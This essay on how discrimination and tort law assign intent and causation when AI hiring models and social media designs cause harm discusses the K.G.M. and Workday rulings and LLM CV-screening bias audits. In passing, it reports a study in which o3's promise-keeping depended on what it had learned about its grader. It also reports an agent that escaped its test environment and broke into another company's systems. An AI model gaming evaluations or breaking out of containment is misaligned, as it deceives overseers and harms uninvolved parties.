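A Los Angeles jury heard a case much like this in *K.G.M. v. Meta*. A 20-year-old woman said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. The design choices at issue included engagement maximisation, as Hilbert notes, and features such as autoplay. The law firm Crowell & Moring's note *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* describes internal documents in which executives discussed the products' addictive effects on children, and evidence that the companies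 had deliberately designed them to hook young users.

On March 25, 2026, the jury found against both companies, though not unanimously. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) gives the split as 70% to Meta and 30% to Google, YouTube's owner, so Meta's share was $4.2 million and Google's $1.8 million.

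The jury found the companies negligent because they knew or should have known that their designs were likely to be dangerous to minors and failed to warn adequately, MLex reported. It also made the more serious finding that they had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud", which in California does not require an intent to hurt anyone. Under California's *Civil Code section 3294*, malice covers both an intent to injure and despicable conduct "with a willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others". The California Supreme Court held in 1979 that drunk driving can qualify, even if the driver did not mean to cause harm.

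Conscious disregard is more than carelessness. The Judicial Council of California's *Punitive Damages* (2007), a model jury instruction, requires the defendant to have been aware of the probable dangerous consequences. It also requires "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not".

YouTube's lawyers argued afterwards that the evidence of conscious disregard was too weak for punitive damages, according to KFI AM 640's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case* (2026). Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused a new trial on June 9, 2026. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from the claimant's side, quotes her as finding substantial evidence that Meta's operation of Instagram "involved a willful and conscious disregard" for minors' rights and safety. She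 also found substantial evidence that Google's YouTube had put profits ahead of their safety.

She also rejected the argument that these claims were covered by Section 230, the federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (Sunil, 2026) reports that she held the law does not address the companies' own design choices. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), so the verdict may be overturned. Later cases have led to settlements but few legal rulings. In August, Meta agreed to settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every state, and by the end of October it had settled with both claimants in the next Los Angeles trial, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During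 Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

If the companies profited by making children use the apps compulsively, then by Anscombe's point about means, they intended the compulsive use. The depression that followed was a side effect, which they could at most have known about or disregarded. Such knowledge or disregard was enough for punitive damages in California. A claimant who had to meet Feeney's standard would probably have lost on the same documents, because the companies kept their designs in spite of the harm rather than because of it.

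### A proxy kept because it is accurate

Suppose the developer of the hiring model learns that its penalty for career gaps mostly affects women, and keeps the penalty because it improves accuracy. Hazen Paper seems to protect this developer, because career gaps and sex are distinct and the developer is acting on the gap.

That defence depends on why the gap is useful. If men and women with career gaps both leave jobs sooner, the employer can learn something about both from the gap, much as it can from length of service. In the earlier worked example, though, recruiters had ignored the gaps, so the gap improved predictions only because it helped the model infer who was a woman.

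A developer who has compared applicants within each sex would know this. If he still keeps the penalty, he is relying on information about sex. He may say that he wanted only accuracy, but he is getting it by guessing applicants' sex. The claimant would have a good argument that this is the kind of proxy use that Hazen Paper left open. The developer would answer that an employer who targets pensions to get rid of older workers has a view about age, whereas he used whatever feature training found. I think the claimant has the stronger argument, but only if the developer knew where the accuracy came from. A developer who never made the comparison could honestly believe that the gap mattered in itself.

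### A developer who avoids testing

A developer may be tempted not to test its model if the results could be used against it in court. The doctrine of wilful blindness addresses this by treating some deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The Supreme Court set out the requirements in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. A company had copied a competitor's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind only if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

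A manager meets both requirements if an engineer tells him that the model probably marks women down, he believes it, and he cancels the test that would confirm it. A developer who never thought of testing does not meet them, but he may be negligent, or reckless if he saw a serious risk and did nothing. Deleting applicants' sex from the records is ambiguous, because it makes the disparity harder to measure but is also a common way to protect privacy or, mistakenly, to try to make the model fair.

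Wilful blindness can substitute for knowledge but not for purpose. It would help a claimant suing for an intentional tort. It might also help a claimant who accuses a supplier of aiding an employer's discrimination. Mobley lost such a claim at first, partly because he had not alleged that Workday knew its customers were discriminating. In a disparate-treatment case, wilful blindness would establish only awareness, and Mobley's argument based on awareness failed. The cancelled test could still be circumstantial evidence that the manager wanted the result.

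### Whether knowing indifference should count as intent

Some of these outcomes seem too lenient on developers. A company can measure the harm its model does to a group, decide that fixing it is not worth the money, and still not have intended that harm under discrimination law. The case for changing this rests largely on scale. One decision to keep a model can affect millions of people, far more than a biased recruiter meets. Hilbert applies OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania to 900 million users, and gets 630,000 people a week. The figure shows how many people a tiny percentage can represent, though not that ChatGPT harmed them.

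Hilbert argues that people should be liable if their deliberate choices made a category of harm a foreseeable risk and they chose to take that risk, even if no one intended the specific output.

Scale also creates a difficulty for this argument. Suppose a product seriously harms one user in 10,000. With 100 users, the chance that it harms anyone is about 1%. With a million users, it will harm about 100, so the developer can be practically certain that someone will be harmed. Even if the developer takes the same care in both cases, only the second looks like intent under the "substantially certain" rule. The same reasoning implies that every carmaker intends fatal crashes. To avoid this, the current Restatement recommends that courts limit the rule to harm that the defendant knows will happen to a particular person, or to someone in a small group in one place. The applicants whom a mass-market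 hiring model will reject don't fit either description, so importing the tort definition into discrimination law might change less than its supporters hope.

Critics also reply that the proposal turns intent into negligence. They are right if the test is foreseeability, since whether a defendant should have foreseen a category of harm is the kind of question the K.G.M. jury answered when it found negligence. A rule that defined intent as knowing about a gap and releasing the model anyway would avoid that objection, but it would put the developers who test most carefully at the greatest risk of liability, because audits nearly always find some gap. Gao and colleagues, for example, found that 11 of the 13 models they tested favoured one sex to some degree. Courts would then have to rely heavily on the doctrine of wilful blindness to hold less careful developers liable.

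The rule could be narrower still and cover only a developer who knows of a large disparity and refuses a cheap fix. The maker of the health algorithm would have been covered if it had known about the racial bias and rejected the new target that removed most of it. This version seems to me the most defensible. But a court applying it would have to weigh the cost of the fix against the harm, as courts do in negligence cases, so the critics' point would still partly apply.

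The legal scholar Yavar Bathaee, whose work *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* discusses, would govern AI through negligence or strict liability (liability without fault) instead of intent, depending on the risk. Outside discrimination law, claimants can already use both. Under Title VII, a claimant who can prove only knowing indifference must rely on disparate impact, which brings no compensatory or punitive damages. Yet in Los Angeles, Meta and Google had to pay $3 million in punitive damages for a similar state of mind. Congress could close that gap by allowing damages for knowing disregard without changing the definition of intent.

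## Whose intent counts

A claimant who alleges that a hiring model discriminated intentionally has to identify whose intent it was. It might be the intent of an engineer at the developer, the developer as a company, the employer that deployed the model, the firm that supplied the training data, or a recruiter who used the results. Some writers also consider the model itself. A bad motive leads to liability only if the relevant law covers the person or company that had it, and the federal employment laws do not cover several of these parties.

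### Individuals and the companies they work for

If a manager at the employer adjusts the model to reject more women, he has the intent, but in the western states the women cannot sue him personally under Title VII. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), which dismissed Derek Mobley's intent claims against Workday, explains why. In *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), the federal appeals court for the region held that individual supervisors are not liable under Title VII or the age discrimination law. Title VII exempts employers with fewer than 15 workers, and the appeals court found it inconceivable that Congress had protected small firms but exposed individual employees to liability. It also expected that an employer that had to pay for a manager's discrimination would soon stop it.

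The manager's intent still counts, but as the company's intent. A company can have intentions only through its people, so the law has to decide whose intentions to attribute to it. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) mentions two answers that courts developed for corporate crime. One makes the company responsible for what any employee does within the scope of the job, and the other attributes the intent of senior officials to the company. A junior engineer who secretly rigs a model could make the company liable under the first approach but probably not under the second.

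Intent is easy to find when the deployer wrote the discriminatory rule, because somebody had to choose its terms. Hilbert cites a system that in 2020 automatically rejected women over 54 and men over 59 who applied to iTutorGroup, which paid $365,000 to settle a suit by the EEOC. With a trained model, perhaps nobody chose the discriminatory pattern, and the people who shaped the model may work for a different company from the one that rejects applicants.

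### Mobley v. Workday

Mobley faced this difficulty when he sued Workday, a software vendor. The federal laws on race, age and disability discrimination in hiring apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024, partly because, according to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024), it was unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools" he was complaining about.

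In his second complaint, Mobley gave three grounds for applying the statutes to Workday. Judge Lin rejected the first, that Workday was an employment agency, because such agencies find candidates for employers. Mobley had found the jobs himself and encountered Workday's software only when he clicked through to apply. She did not rule on the third, that Workday was an "indirect employer", meaning a company that interferes with a person's relationship with an actual or prospective employer.

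The second argument succeeded. All three statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Judge Lin held that a company can be an agent when an employer delegates to it a function employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants or deciding who gets an interview. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated such functions to Workday. Workday's website advertised that its software could move candidates forward or "disposition" them automatically. Mobley had received rejections in the middle of the night, and one employer had turned him down for a job that matched the contract work he was already doing for it.

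The legal agent in this ruling is Workday the company, not its software. Judge Lin saw no reason to treat Workday differently because it screened applicants with AI instead of having staff read their CVs. She compared it to an outside firm that ran an employer's pension scheme, using mortality tables that led to higher payments for men. An appeals court had held that firm liable as the employer's agent. If Workday were right, she reasoned, the firm could have escaped liability by selling the employer an automated system that did the same calculations.

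She also explained which software companies would not be agents. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and then discarded everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker would not be liable, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. An email provider would not be liable for carrying the rejection letters either.

Many real cases are harder than these examples. An employer could paste 200 CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and ask for the best ten. The chatbot would take part in the decision, as Workday's tools allegedly did, but its developer could reply that nobody had delegated any hiring to it. The ruling helps the claimant because it focuses on the function that the employer has handed over. However, it concerned a company that sells hiring software to employers, so a chatbot's developer could reasonably argue that the ruling does not apply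 to it.

### The supplier with a secret filter

At the hearing, Judge Lin asked Workday's lawyer about her example of a tool that secretly rejects graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer accepted that no one could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless the employer knew what was happening.

Without the agency rule, a rejected graduate would have nobody to sue for intentional discrimination under these statutes. The employer has no discriminatory intent, and the supplier, which does, is neither an employer nor an employment agency. Under *Miller*, the supplier's engineers are not personally liable. California's ban on aiding and abetting discrimination would not help, because it requires an employer that has itself discriminated and a helper that knows about the discrimination. Judge Lin concluded that Congress had closed this gap by including agents in the definition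 of an employer.

The gap may be a little narrower than her example suggests. The Civil Rights Act of 1866, under which Mobley also sued, covers race discrimination in contracts and is not confined to employers. But it does not cover sex or age, so a supplier that secretly screened out women would fit her example better. The graduate could also bring a disparate-impact claim against the employer, but could not recover compensatory or punitive damages.

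The agency ruling has limits as a precedent. It comes from a trial court, which had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true. Workday raised its main objection to agency liability only at the hearing. Judge Lin held that this was too late, but she also considered the objection and rejected it. Three appeals courts elsewhere have accepted similar liability for companies that run part of an employer's business, but the appeals court that covers California has not ruled on the question.

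### The Workday case since 2024

Rulings since then have mostly favoured the applicants, but none has revived the intent claims. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California preliminarily certified the age claim as a collective action, which let Mobley invite other applicants over 40 to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard for this step a "low bar". More than 15,000 people have since joined.

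On March 6, 2026, Judge Lin held that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination law. Appeals courts in two other regions have held the opposite, according to HR Dive (2026). In July the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to let Workday take the question to the appeals court before the case ends.

The ruling most relevant to whose intent counts came on June 22, 2026. The applicants had added claims under California's employment discrimination law, and Workday argued that its liability as an agent depended on its customers' liability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Judge Lin disagreed. She relied on a 2023 decision in which the California Supreme Court held that an agent is directly liable for its own part in activities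 that the law regulates. Under that rule, a supplier with a secret filter could not avoid liability just because its customers were innocent. The rule can also protect people outside California, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in the state.

In the same ruling, Judge Lin allowed a claim that the software uses proxies for illness. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives gaps in employment history as an example. Workday replied that its technology looks only at job qualifications and that the tools "don't make hiring decisions".

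Workday developed that reply in two filings on November 10, 2026, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. Workday opposed a class action that could include millions of applicants and asked the court to break up the age collective. It said recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so the court would have to settle the agency question job by job. The three features at issue came from two companies, which trained them on different data, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on.

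Workday also argued that the applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of these features and the nearly 500 that had not. If that is right, it weakens the second link, from the design of the tools to the rejections. But this is Workday's reading of the applicants' statements. Most applications end in rejection or silence anyway, so such a crude comparison could easily miss a real effect. Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

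Nobody has yet found Workday liable. The applicants can still try to restore the intent claims, though the court has let Workday withhold its bias-testing data as privileged.

### Biased people who influence an unbiased decision

An unbiased person may reject an applicant based on information from someone who is biased. Lawyers call this a "cat's paw" case, after a fable in which a cat burns its paws pulling chestnuts out of a fire for a monkey that flattered it.

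The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and an Army reservist, and his two supervisors resented the time he spent on duty. One asked a colleague to help "get rid of him" and gave Staub a disciplinary warning under a rule that, according to Staub, did not exist. The other later reported him for disobeying the warning. The head of human resources, who had nothing against reservists, read his file and fired him. A jury awarded him $57,640 under a law that protects reservists and closely resembles Title VII. An appeals court threw out the verdict because the head of human resources had looked into the matter herself and not relied only on the supervisors.

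The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of bias, intending to get an employee fired, and the act is a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause of the firing. The final decision-maker's own judgment does not break this causal link. Her own investigation does not automatically break it either, but the employer is not liable if it proves that the investigation led to a firing for reasons unrelated to the biased report.

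Staub had also argued that a biased entry in his file was enough, even if the supervisors were not trying to get him fired. The majority rejected this, holding that the supervisors had to intend the firing, and that it was not sufficient for the firing to be a foreseeable result of the entry. This requirement matters for AI because many of the people whose prejudices end up in a model never thought about the applicants it would later reject.

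Suppose a developer pays 50 labellers to rate 1,000 old job applications each, and one of them marks down every woman. If she does it to make the model reject women, she resembles the supervisors in *Staub*, although she does not know which women will be rejected. If she does it only because she thinks less of women's CVs, she does not intend any rejection, and no one would be liable under *Staub* for the effect of her bias. Even in the first case, the claimant would have to show that her ratings changed the outcome. She supplied only 2% of the ratings, so the other 49 labellers' ratings may have outweighed hers.

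*Past hiring decisions.* Suppose an employer's recruiters deliberately rejected women for years, and a developer trains a model on their decisions. The recruiters intended to reject the women who applied to them, not a woman who applies five years later to a model they had never heard of, so her claim based on their intent would probably fail. This seems harsh, since the model is copying intentional discrimination. She would have a better claim based on the intent of whoever chose the data. A manager who knew about the recruiters' prejudice and used their decisions because he wanted the model to reject women too has his own discriminatory purpose, so her claim would not depend on the recruiters' intent.

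The cat's paw rule fits well when a manager adds a penalty for career gaps to a model in order to keep women out. The model takes the place of the head of human resources, whose independent judgment did not protect the hospital, so a calculation that applies the manager's penalty should not protect the manager's employer. The Supreme Court said that a later event replaces the original cause only if it has an independent origin and was not foreseeable. A developer could invoke this if a manager's biased examples caused quite different behaviour, as narrow fine-tuning sometimes does. The Court left open what happens when someone intends one kind of harm to an employee and causes another.

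Staub's supervisors and the head of human resources all worked for the same hospital, whereas a biased manager at a supplier and the recruiter who follows the model's scores work for different companies. If the supplier is the employer's legal agent, a claimant could argue that the supplier's intent should make the employer liable too, even if the employer knew nothing about it. Workday's lawyer assumed otherwise at the hearing, and Judge Lin did not need to decide the question.

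Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, preferred a narrower rule. According to the Federalist Society's summary, he would have held employers liable when the decision-maker "merely rubberstamps" a biased recommendation or ignores a warning about bias without investigating. Many recruiters who use screening software would meet even that test for liability, because the software is meant to save them from reading every application.

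### When no one employee knows enough

Several teams may contribute to a harmful design while each knows only some of the relevant facts. Suppose a developer's data team knows that the model penalises career gaps. The research team knows that most people with career gaps in its data are women. The product manager, who knows neither fact, approves the launch. The company has enough information to predict that the model will disadvantage women, but nobody there has predicted it.

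Courts disagree about whether a claimant may combine the knowledge, intent and acts of different employees. In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England for failing to report large cash withdrawals, and allowed the jury to combine what different employees knew. Another appeals court refused to allow this in a 2010 case about false claims for government money. In *Staub*, the U.S. Supreme Court discussed the related question of whether a claimant can combine one employee's malice with another's harmful act. The Court did not settle the general rule, noting that courts had gone both ways, but it thought it "a considerable stretch" to call one person's malice a motivating factor in another person's innocent decision.

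Combining what different employees know could help a claimant where knowledge is enough to establish intent, as it is for intentional torts. It would do little for a disparate-treatment claim. Three employees who each know one fact may together know that a model will reject more women, but combining their knowledge does not show that any of them wanted that result.

A company might want to keep its teams apart so that nobody has all the relevant information. *Staub* gives some reason to think courts would resist this. The majority objected to the hospital's argument partly because accepting it would let an employer protect itself by isolating the final decision-maker from the supervisors who write the reports.

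### The model's own intent

Modern models can look purposeful. Højmark and colleagues tested a late version of o3 and found that whether it kept a promise depended largely on what it had learned about its grader. Even if this goal-seeking counted as intent, a claimant could not sue the model. Mukherjee and Chang note that AI is property under current American law, and that Idaho and Utah have passed statutes denying it legal personhood. If a model did have a discriminatory purpose, a court would still have to explain why a person or company should answer for it.

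In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin start from the premise that current AI programs have no intentions in the human sense. If liability depended on intention, companies could escape it by using AI in place of employees. Ayres and Balkin compare AI programs to agents who act for other people and create risks for third parties. They want the law to apply objective standards to the people and organisations that design, deploy and use these programs. A court might require reasonable care, impose liability without fault, or presume that a company intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions.

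The first two standards don't require a finding of intent, and one of them already exists in negligence law. The presumption is harder to fit into discrimination law, because the Supreme Court rejected much the same argument in *Feeney*. Congress could adopt the presumption for AI, but a trial court could hardly do so while *Feeney* stands.

Mukherjee and Chang instead treat the model's behaviour as evidence about people. In one of their examples, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates other AI programs that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user never asked for copying, and the programs cannot be defendants. Mukherjee and Chang would treat how the system pursues goals as a proxy for intent, how it predicts outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and what safety measures it has as a proxy for care. They would then map how each person, company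 and program contributed to the harm, and use the map to divide the blame among the humans.

This could help a court decide whether a developer was careless, because missing safeguards are visible in the product and somebody was responsible for them. It is much weaker evidence of purpose. Any measure of the model's goals would be the same for the two managers who shipped the same version of the hiring model for different reasons, so a court would have to examine the managers to tell them apart.

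### Hilbert's layers of intent

Hilbert thinks the people behind a model are easier to find than this debate implies. He divides the making and use of an AI system into five layers, numbered 0 to 4, and says an identifiable person makes deliberate choices at each one. The table applies his layers to the invented hiring model.

| Layer | Who makes the choices | In the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | Investors and the developer | Predict past hiring decisions |
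| 1. Training and alignment | The developer | Choose old applications and penalise career gaps |
| 2. Deployment | The provider or deployer | Tell the model to favour long careers ahead |
| 3. Use | The user | Ask for a shortlist of ten |
| 4. Care after launch | Users and operators | Notice the gap between men and women, and act on it |

For each layer, Hilbert asks whether the party intended the conduct, whether its choices caused a foreseeable harm, and what share of the responsibility it should bear. Responsibility can move between layers. Hilbert gives the analogy of a die that would cause damage if a particular number were rolled five times in a row, which its maker knows has a chance of about 0.01%. If the maker gives a clear warning, much of the responsibility may pass to the person who keeps rolling. Likewise, a user who deliberately gets around a model's safeguards may take on responsibility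 that would otherwise belong to the developer. Texas gives developers a defence when somebody else misuses their system.

Data suppliers have no layer of their own, and Hilbert admits that each company's share is hard to prove when one supplies data, a second trains the model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it. He suggests borrowing from American law on polluted land, under which each contributor pays for its share of the clean-up and must prove it if it owes less. He also points to a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot from Character Technologies. Google did not run the chatbot, but it remained a defendant because it had allegedly contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks. A supplier's knowledge can be enough in a case like that, but a disparate-treatment claim would require a discriminatory purpose and a legal basis for applying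 the statute to the supplier.

Hilbert claims that the chain of human intention from objective to output never breaks. He argues that people set up the arrangement even when one model supplies the feedback that trains another. He says the chain would break only if a system could replace its own objective with one that owed nothing to human input, and that no such system exists.

The claim is plausible if it means that every output has deliberate human acts behind it. Those acts do not show that anyone intended the harm, as the health algorithm's bias illustrates. In another of Hilbert's examples, an operator switched off an AI agent's safety controls and told it to score well on a cybersecurity test. The agent escaped its test environment and broke into an unrelated company's systems over four and a half days. The operator intended to run the test without the controls, but Hilbert does not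 suggest that the operator intended the break-in.

Hilbert allows for this distinction by first asking, following Anscombe, under what description an act was intentional. A developer who trains a hiring model may intentionally reduce its prediction errors without intentionally rejecting women, although the same act does both.

He also accepts that people rarely intend a model's harmful output. He replies that responsibility comes in degrees, so a weaker intention reduces a person's responsibility without removing it. The chain, he writes, is "only more or less attenuated". This works well in a negligence case, where a court can hold the health algorithm's manufacturer to a standard of reasonable care regardless of its intent. But it is a poor answer to a disparate-treatment claim based on a neutral feature, because *Feeney* requires purpose, and a developer's knowledge that harm would result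 is not enough.

Hilbert also overstates the Workday case by describing it as holding a company liable as a principal for the acts of its AI agent. Judge Lin treated Workday as the agent and its customers as the principals, and she only allowed the claims to continue.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), a press release from the office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, cites chatbots that had coaxed children into self-harm as an example of the danger.

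The statute bars a defendant from arguing that its AI model acted by itself, but allows any other defence. The defendant can still present evidence about causation or foreseeability, or show that someone else was at fault. A developer could argue, for example, that nobody could have foreseen what its model did.

The statute does not mention intent and creates no new liability. Where a claimant must prove a discriminatory purpose, a developer that denies having one is disputing part of her case, not raising a defence. But a developer that says "training produced this pattern and none of us chose it" is denying intent in a way that comes close to the defence that the AI acted autonomously. A court would probably have to allow the denial, since otherwise the statute would turn every claim of intentional discrimination by AI into one that needs no intent.

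AB 316 is a state law, so it does not control the defences to Mobley's federal claims, though it could matter to the California claims. Even against those, Workday could keep arguing that its customers' recruiters make the decisions, because the statute lets a defendant point to other people's fault.

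## The but-for test

Once a claimant has established whose intent counts, the but-for test requires her to prove that the outcome would not have happened without it.

The test for age claims comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gross v. FBL Financial Services, Inc.* (2009). In 2003 FBL moved Jack Gross, then 54, to a new post and gave many of his duties to a woman in her early forties whom he had supervised. The trial judge told the jury that Gross should win if age had played a part in the decision, unless FBL proved it would have moved him anyway. The jury awarded him $46,945. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the instruction was wrong. The age discrimination law forbids acting "because of" age, and the majority read those words as requiring the employee to prove that the employer would not have acted but for his age, without the burden ever passing to the employer.

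Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court took the same approach in *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013). A doctor had accused his supervisor of bias against Arabs and Muslims. When a hospital offered him a job, the supervisor's boss objected, and the hospital withdrew the offer. The Court held that an employee who alleges retaliation under Title VII must prove that the employer would not have acted without the wish to retaliate.

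In *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the but-for test to the Civil Rights Act of 1866, one of the laws Derek Mobley invoked against Workday. Under that law, a court must ask "what would have happened if the plaintiff had been white?" When she first sues, before seeing any of the defendant's documents, the claimant must allege facts that make it plausible that she would have been treated differently.

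A person who says that a hiring model was built to reject older applicants has to meet the but-for test. A claimant who alleges intentional sex discrimination under Title VII can use either that test or the easier motivating-factor test, which Congress also provided.

### Several causes can each make the difference

A but-for cause need not be the only cause of an outcome, or even the main one, though lawyers and judges sometimes treat it that way. Bloomberg Law's *Legal Test for Other Job Bias Claims Clarified in LGBT Decision* (2020) cites scholars who say some courts had made this mistake. The Supreme Court corrected it in *Bostock v. Clayton County*. Justice Gorsuch wrote that the test directs a court to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". If one driver runs a red light and hits another who failed to signal a turn, both errors are but-for causes of the crash.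 Congress could have written "solely" into Title VII, as it has in other statutes, but it did not.

Suppose a hiring model starts an applicant at 70 points, takes off 8 because she has no degree and 8 because she is a woman, and interviews everyone with at least 60. She scores 54 and is rejected. A man with the same CV would score 62, and so would a woman with a degree, so her sex and her lack of a degree are both but-for causes of her rejection. The employer cannot avoid liability under this test by showing that she would have been interviewed if she had a degree.

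A but-for cause does have to be necessary, however. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Burrage v. United States* (2014) concerned a man who died after taking heroin along with several other drugs. The dealer who sold him the heroin faced at least 20 years in prison under a law that applied if the death "results from" the drug. The medical examiner thought the man would have been much less likely to die without the heroin, but could not say that he would have lived. The Court held that contributing to the death was not enough. Justice Scalia illustrated this with baseball. A 1–0 win results from the team's one home run, but nobody would say that a 5–2 win resulted from an early home run.

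### When two causes are each enough

If the applicant starts at 66 points instead of 70, the two penalties bring her down to 50. Removing only the penalty for being a woman, or only the one for having no degree, raises her score to 58, which is still a rejection. A court that removed one penalty at a time would find that neither caused the rejection, although she would have had an interview without either. Philosophers and lawyers call this overdetermination.

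Tort law traditionally makes an exception to the but-for test when two causes would each have been enough to produce the harm, and counts both as causes. In *Nassar*, the U.S. Supreme Court mentioned this exception and quoted a comment that cases invoking it are rare. In *Burrage*, the Court did not need to decide whether the exception applied, because nobody had shown that the heroin alone would have killed the man who died.

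Overdetermination may be less rare in trained models, because so many features carry the same information. A model that marks down career gaps may also mark down women's colleges and part-time work, and removing any one of these proxies for sex may leave the same women rejected. A developer could then defend each penalty by pointing to the others. If one manager added all the penalties to keep women out, a court can avoid this problem by asking what would have happened without the manager's motive, since none of the penalties would then exist. The case is harder when the second cause is lawful, like the missing degree. A court that follows *Gross* closely would probably rule against the applicant, because she would have been rejected anyway.

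A person's decision can also be overdetermined. A manager may want fewer women and also believe that people with career gaps quit sooner, and either reason alone might have led him to add the penalty. If the belief about career gaps would have been enough, the forbidden reason is not a but-for cause of the design decision, however strongly he felt it.

### Three counterfactuals

The but-for test depends on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. For a trained model, there are three things we could suppose had been different, and the question being tested changes with each.

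| What changes | What stays fixed | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's sex, race or age, as it appears to the model | The finished model | Whether the output depends on the trait (the last step of the second link) |
| The data, objective or instruction | The applicants | Whether that design decision caused the output (the second link) |
| The developer's motive | What else the developer knew and wanted | Whether the motive caused the design decision (the first link) |

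Testing a developer's intent requires imagining a different motive, rather than a different applicant. With a human decision-maker, imagining a different applicant provides much of the same information. *Bostock v. Clayton County* treats intentional reliance on sex as equivalent to asking whether "changing the employee's sex would have yielded a different choice by the employer". If a boss fires a woman and would have kept a man with the same record, sex was among the boss's reasons. But a model can respond to an applicant's sex even when nobody who built it had sex in mind. A claimant could quote *Bostock* and show that a man would have got the interview, and the developer could reply that the model, not the developer, made the different choice.

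### Changing the applicant

The but-for test is the easiest of the three to apply. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented CVs from 0 to 100. They drew each candidate's work experience, education and skills at random from real-world data for 20 entry-level jobs, then added a random name that suggested a Black or white man or woman. Because the names were assigned at random, a difference in average scores that is too large to be due to chance must come from the names.

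About 35% of the candidates scored 80 or more, which the researchers treated as the cutoff for being hired. The table compares the other groups with white men.

| Name suggests | Average score | Chance of reaching 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Black woman | 0.38 higher | 1.7 percentage points higher |
| White woman | 0.22 higher | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Black man | 0.30 lower | 1.4 percentage points lower |

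Adding a full job advert to the prompt, with or without an equal-opportunity statement, did not change the pattern. The version An and colleagues published in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 covered more models, including GPT-4o. The team reports in VoxDev's *AI in hiring* that leading models favoured women and disadvantaged Black men.

On these figures, giving a man a Black name instead of a white one lowered his score by 0.30, while the same change raised a woman's by 0.16. Across both sexes, Black candidates scored only 0.07 lower, a difference that could easily be chance, so an auditor who did not separate men from women would have missed most of the effect. This matters legally because Title VII protects individuals, and an employer cannot excuse its treatment of a Black man by treating Black women well.

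To tell whether a particular applicant would have got through with a different name, someone has to rerun the same CV, because an average cannot show it. Gao and colleagues did so for race as well as sex, with 24,024 pairs of CVs that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo called back white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black-sounding ones. The name changed the answer in 1,396 pairs. Only the white candidate got a callback in 953 of these, and only the Black candidate did in the other 443. Most of the later models called back Black-sounding names more often, by up to 3.01 points. Even the later models with no clear gap gave the two candidates different answers in at least 547 pairs.

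In each of these pairs the name was a but-for cause of a rejection, but that does not show that race was. Names also differ in length, familiarity and the social class they suggest, and a model near its threshold may change its answer after almost any edit. To separate these effects from race, an auditor would have to replace one white name with another and count how often the answer changes. If it changes nearly as often as in the original pairs, most of the reversals come from the model's instability, not race.

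The results also depend heavily on the task. When University of Washington researchers had three models rank CVs, the models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11% of the time. The result for women is almost the opposite of what An's team found. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier audits of the same version of ChatGPT. One found extensive gender and racial bias in CV screening. The other found neither, but found discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation. A claimant therefore needs to test the employer's actual tool and instructions, but she will rarely have access to them before she sues.

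### What a changed name leaves out

Changing the name on a CV leaves other signals of gender unchanged. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites evidence that employers may infer a candidate's gender from such signals, including the language of the CV, and a model can do the same. If a model is not given names but penalises career gaps, swapping names will not reveal the penalty.

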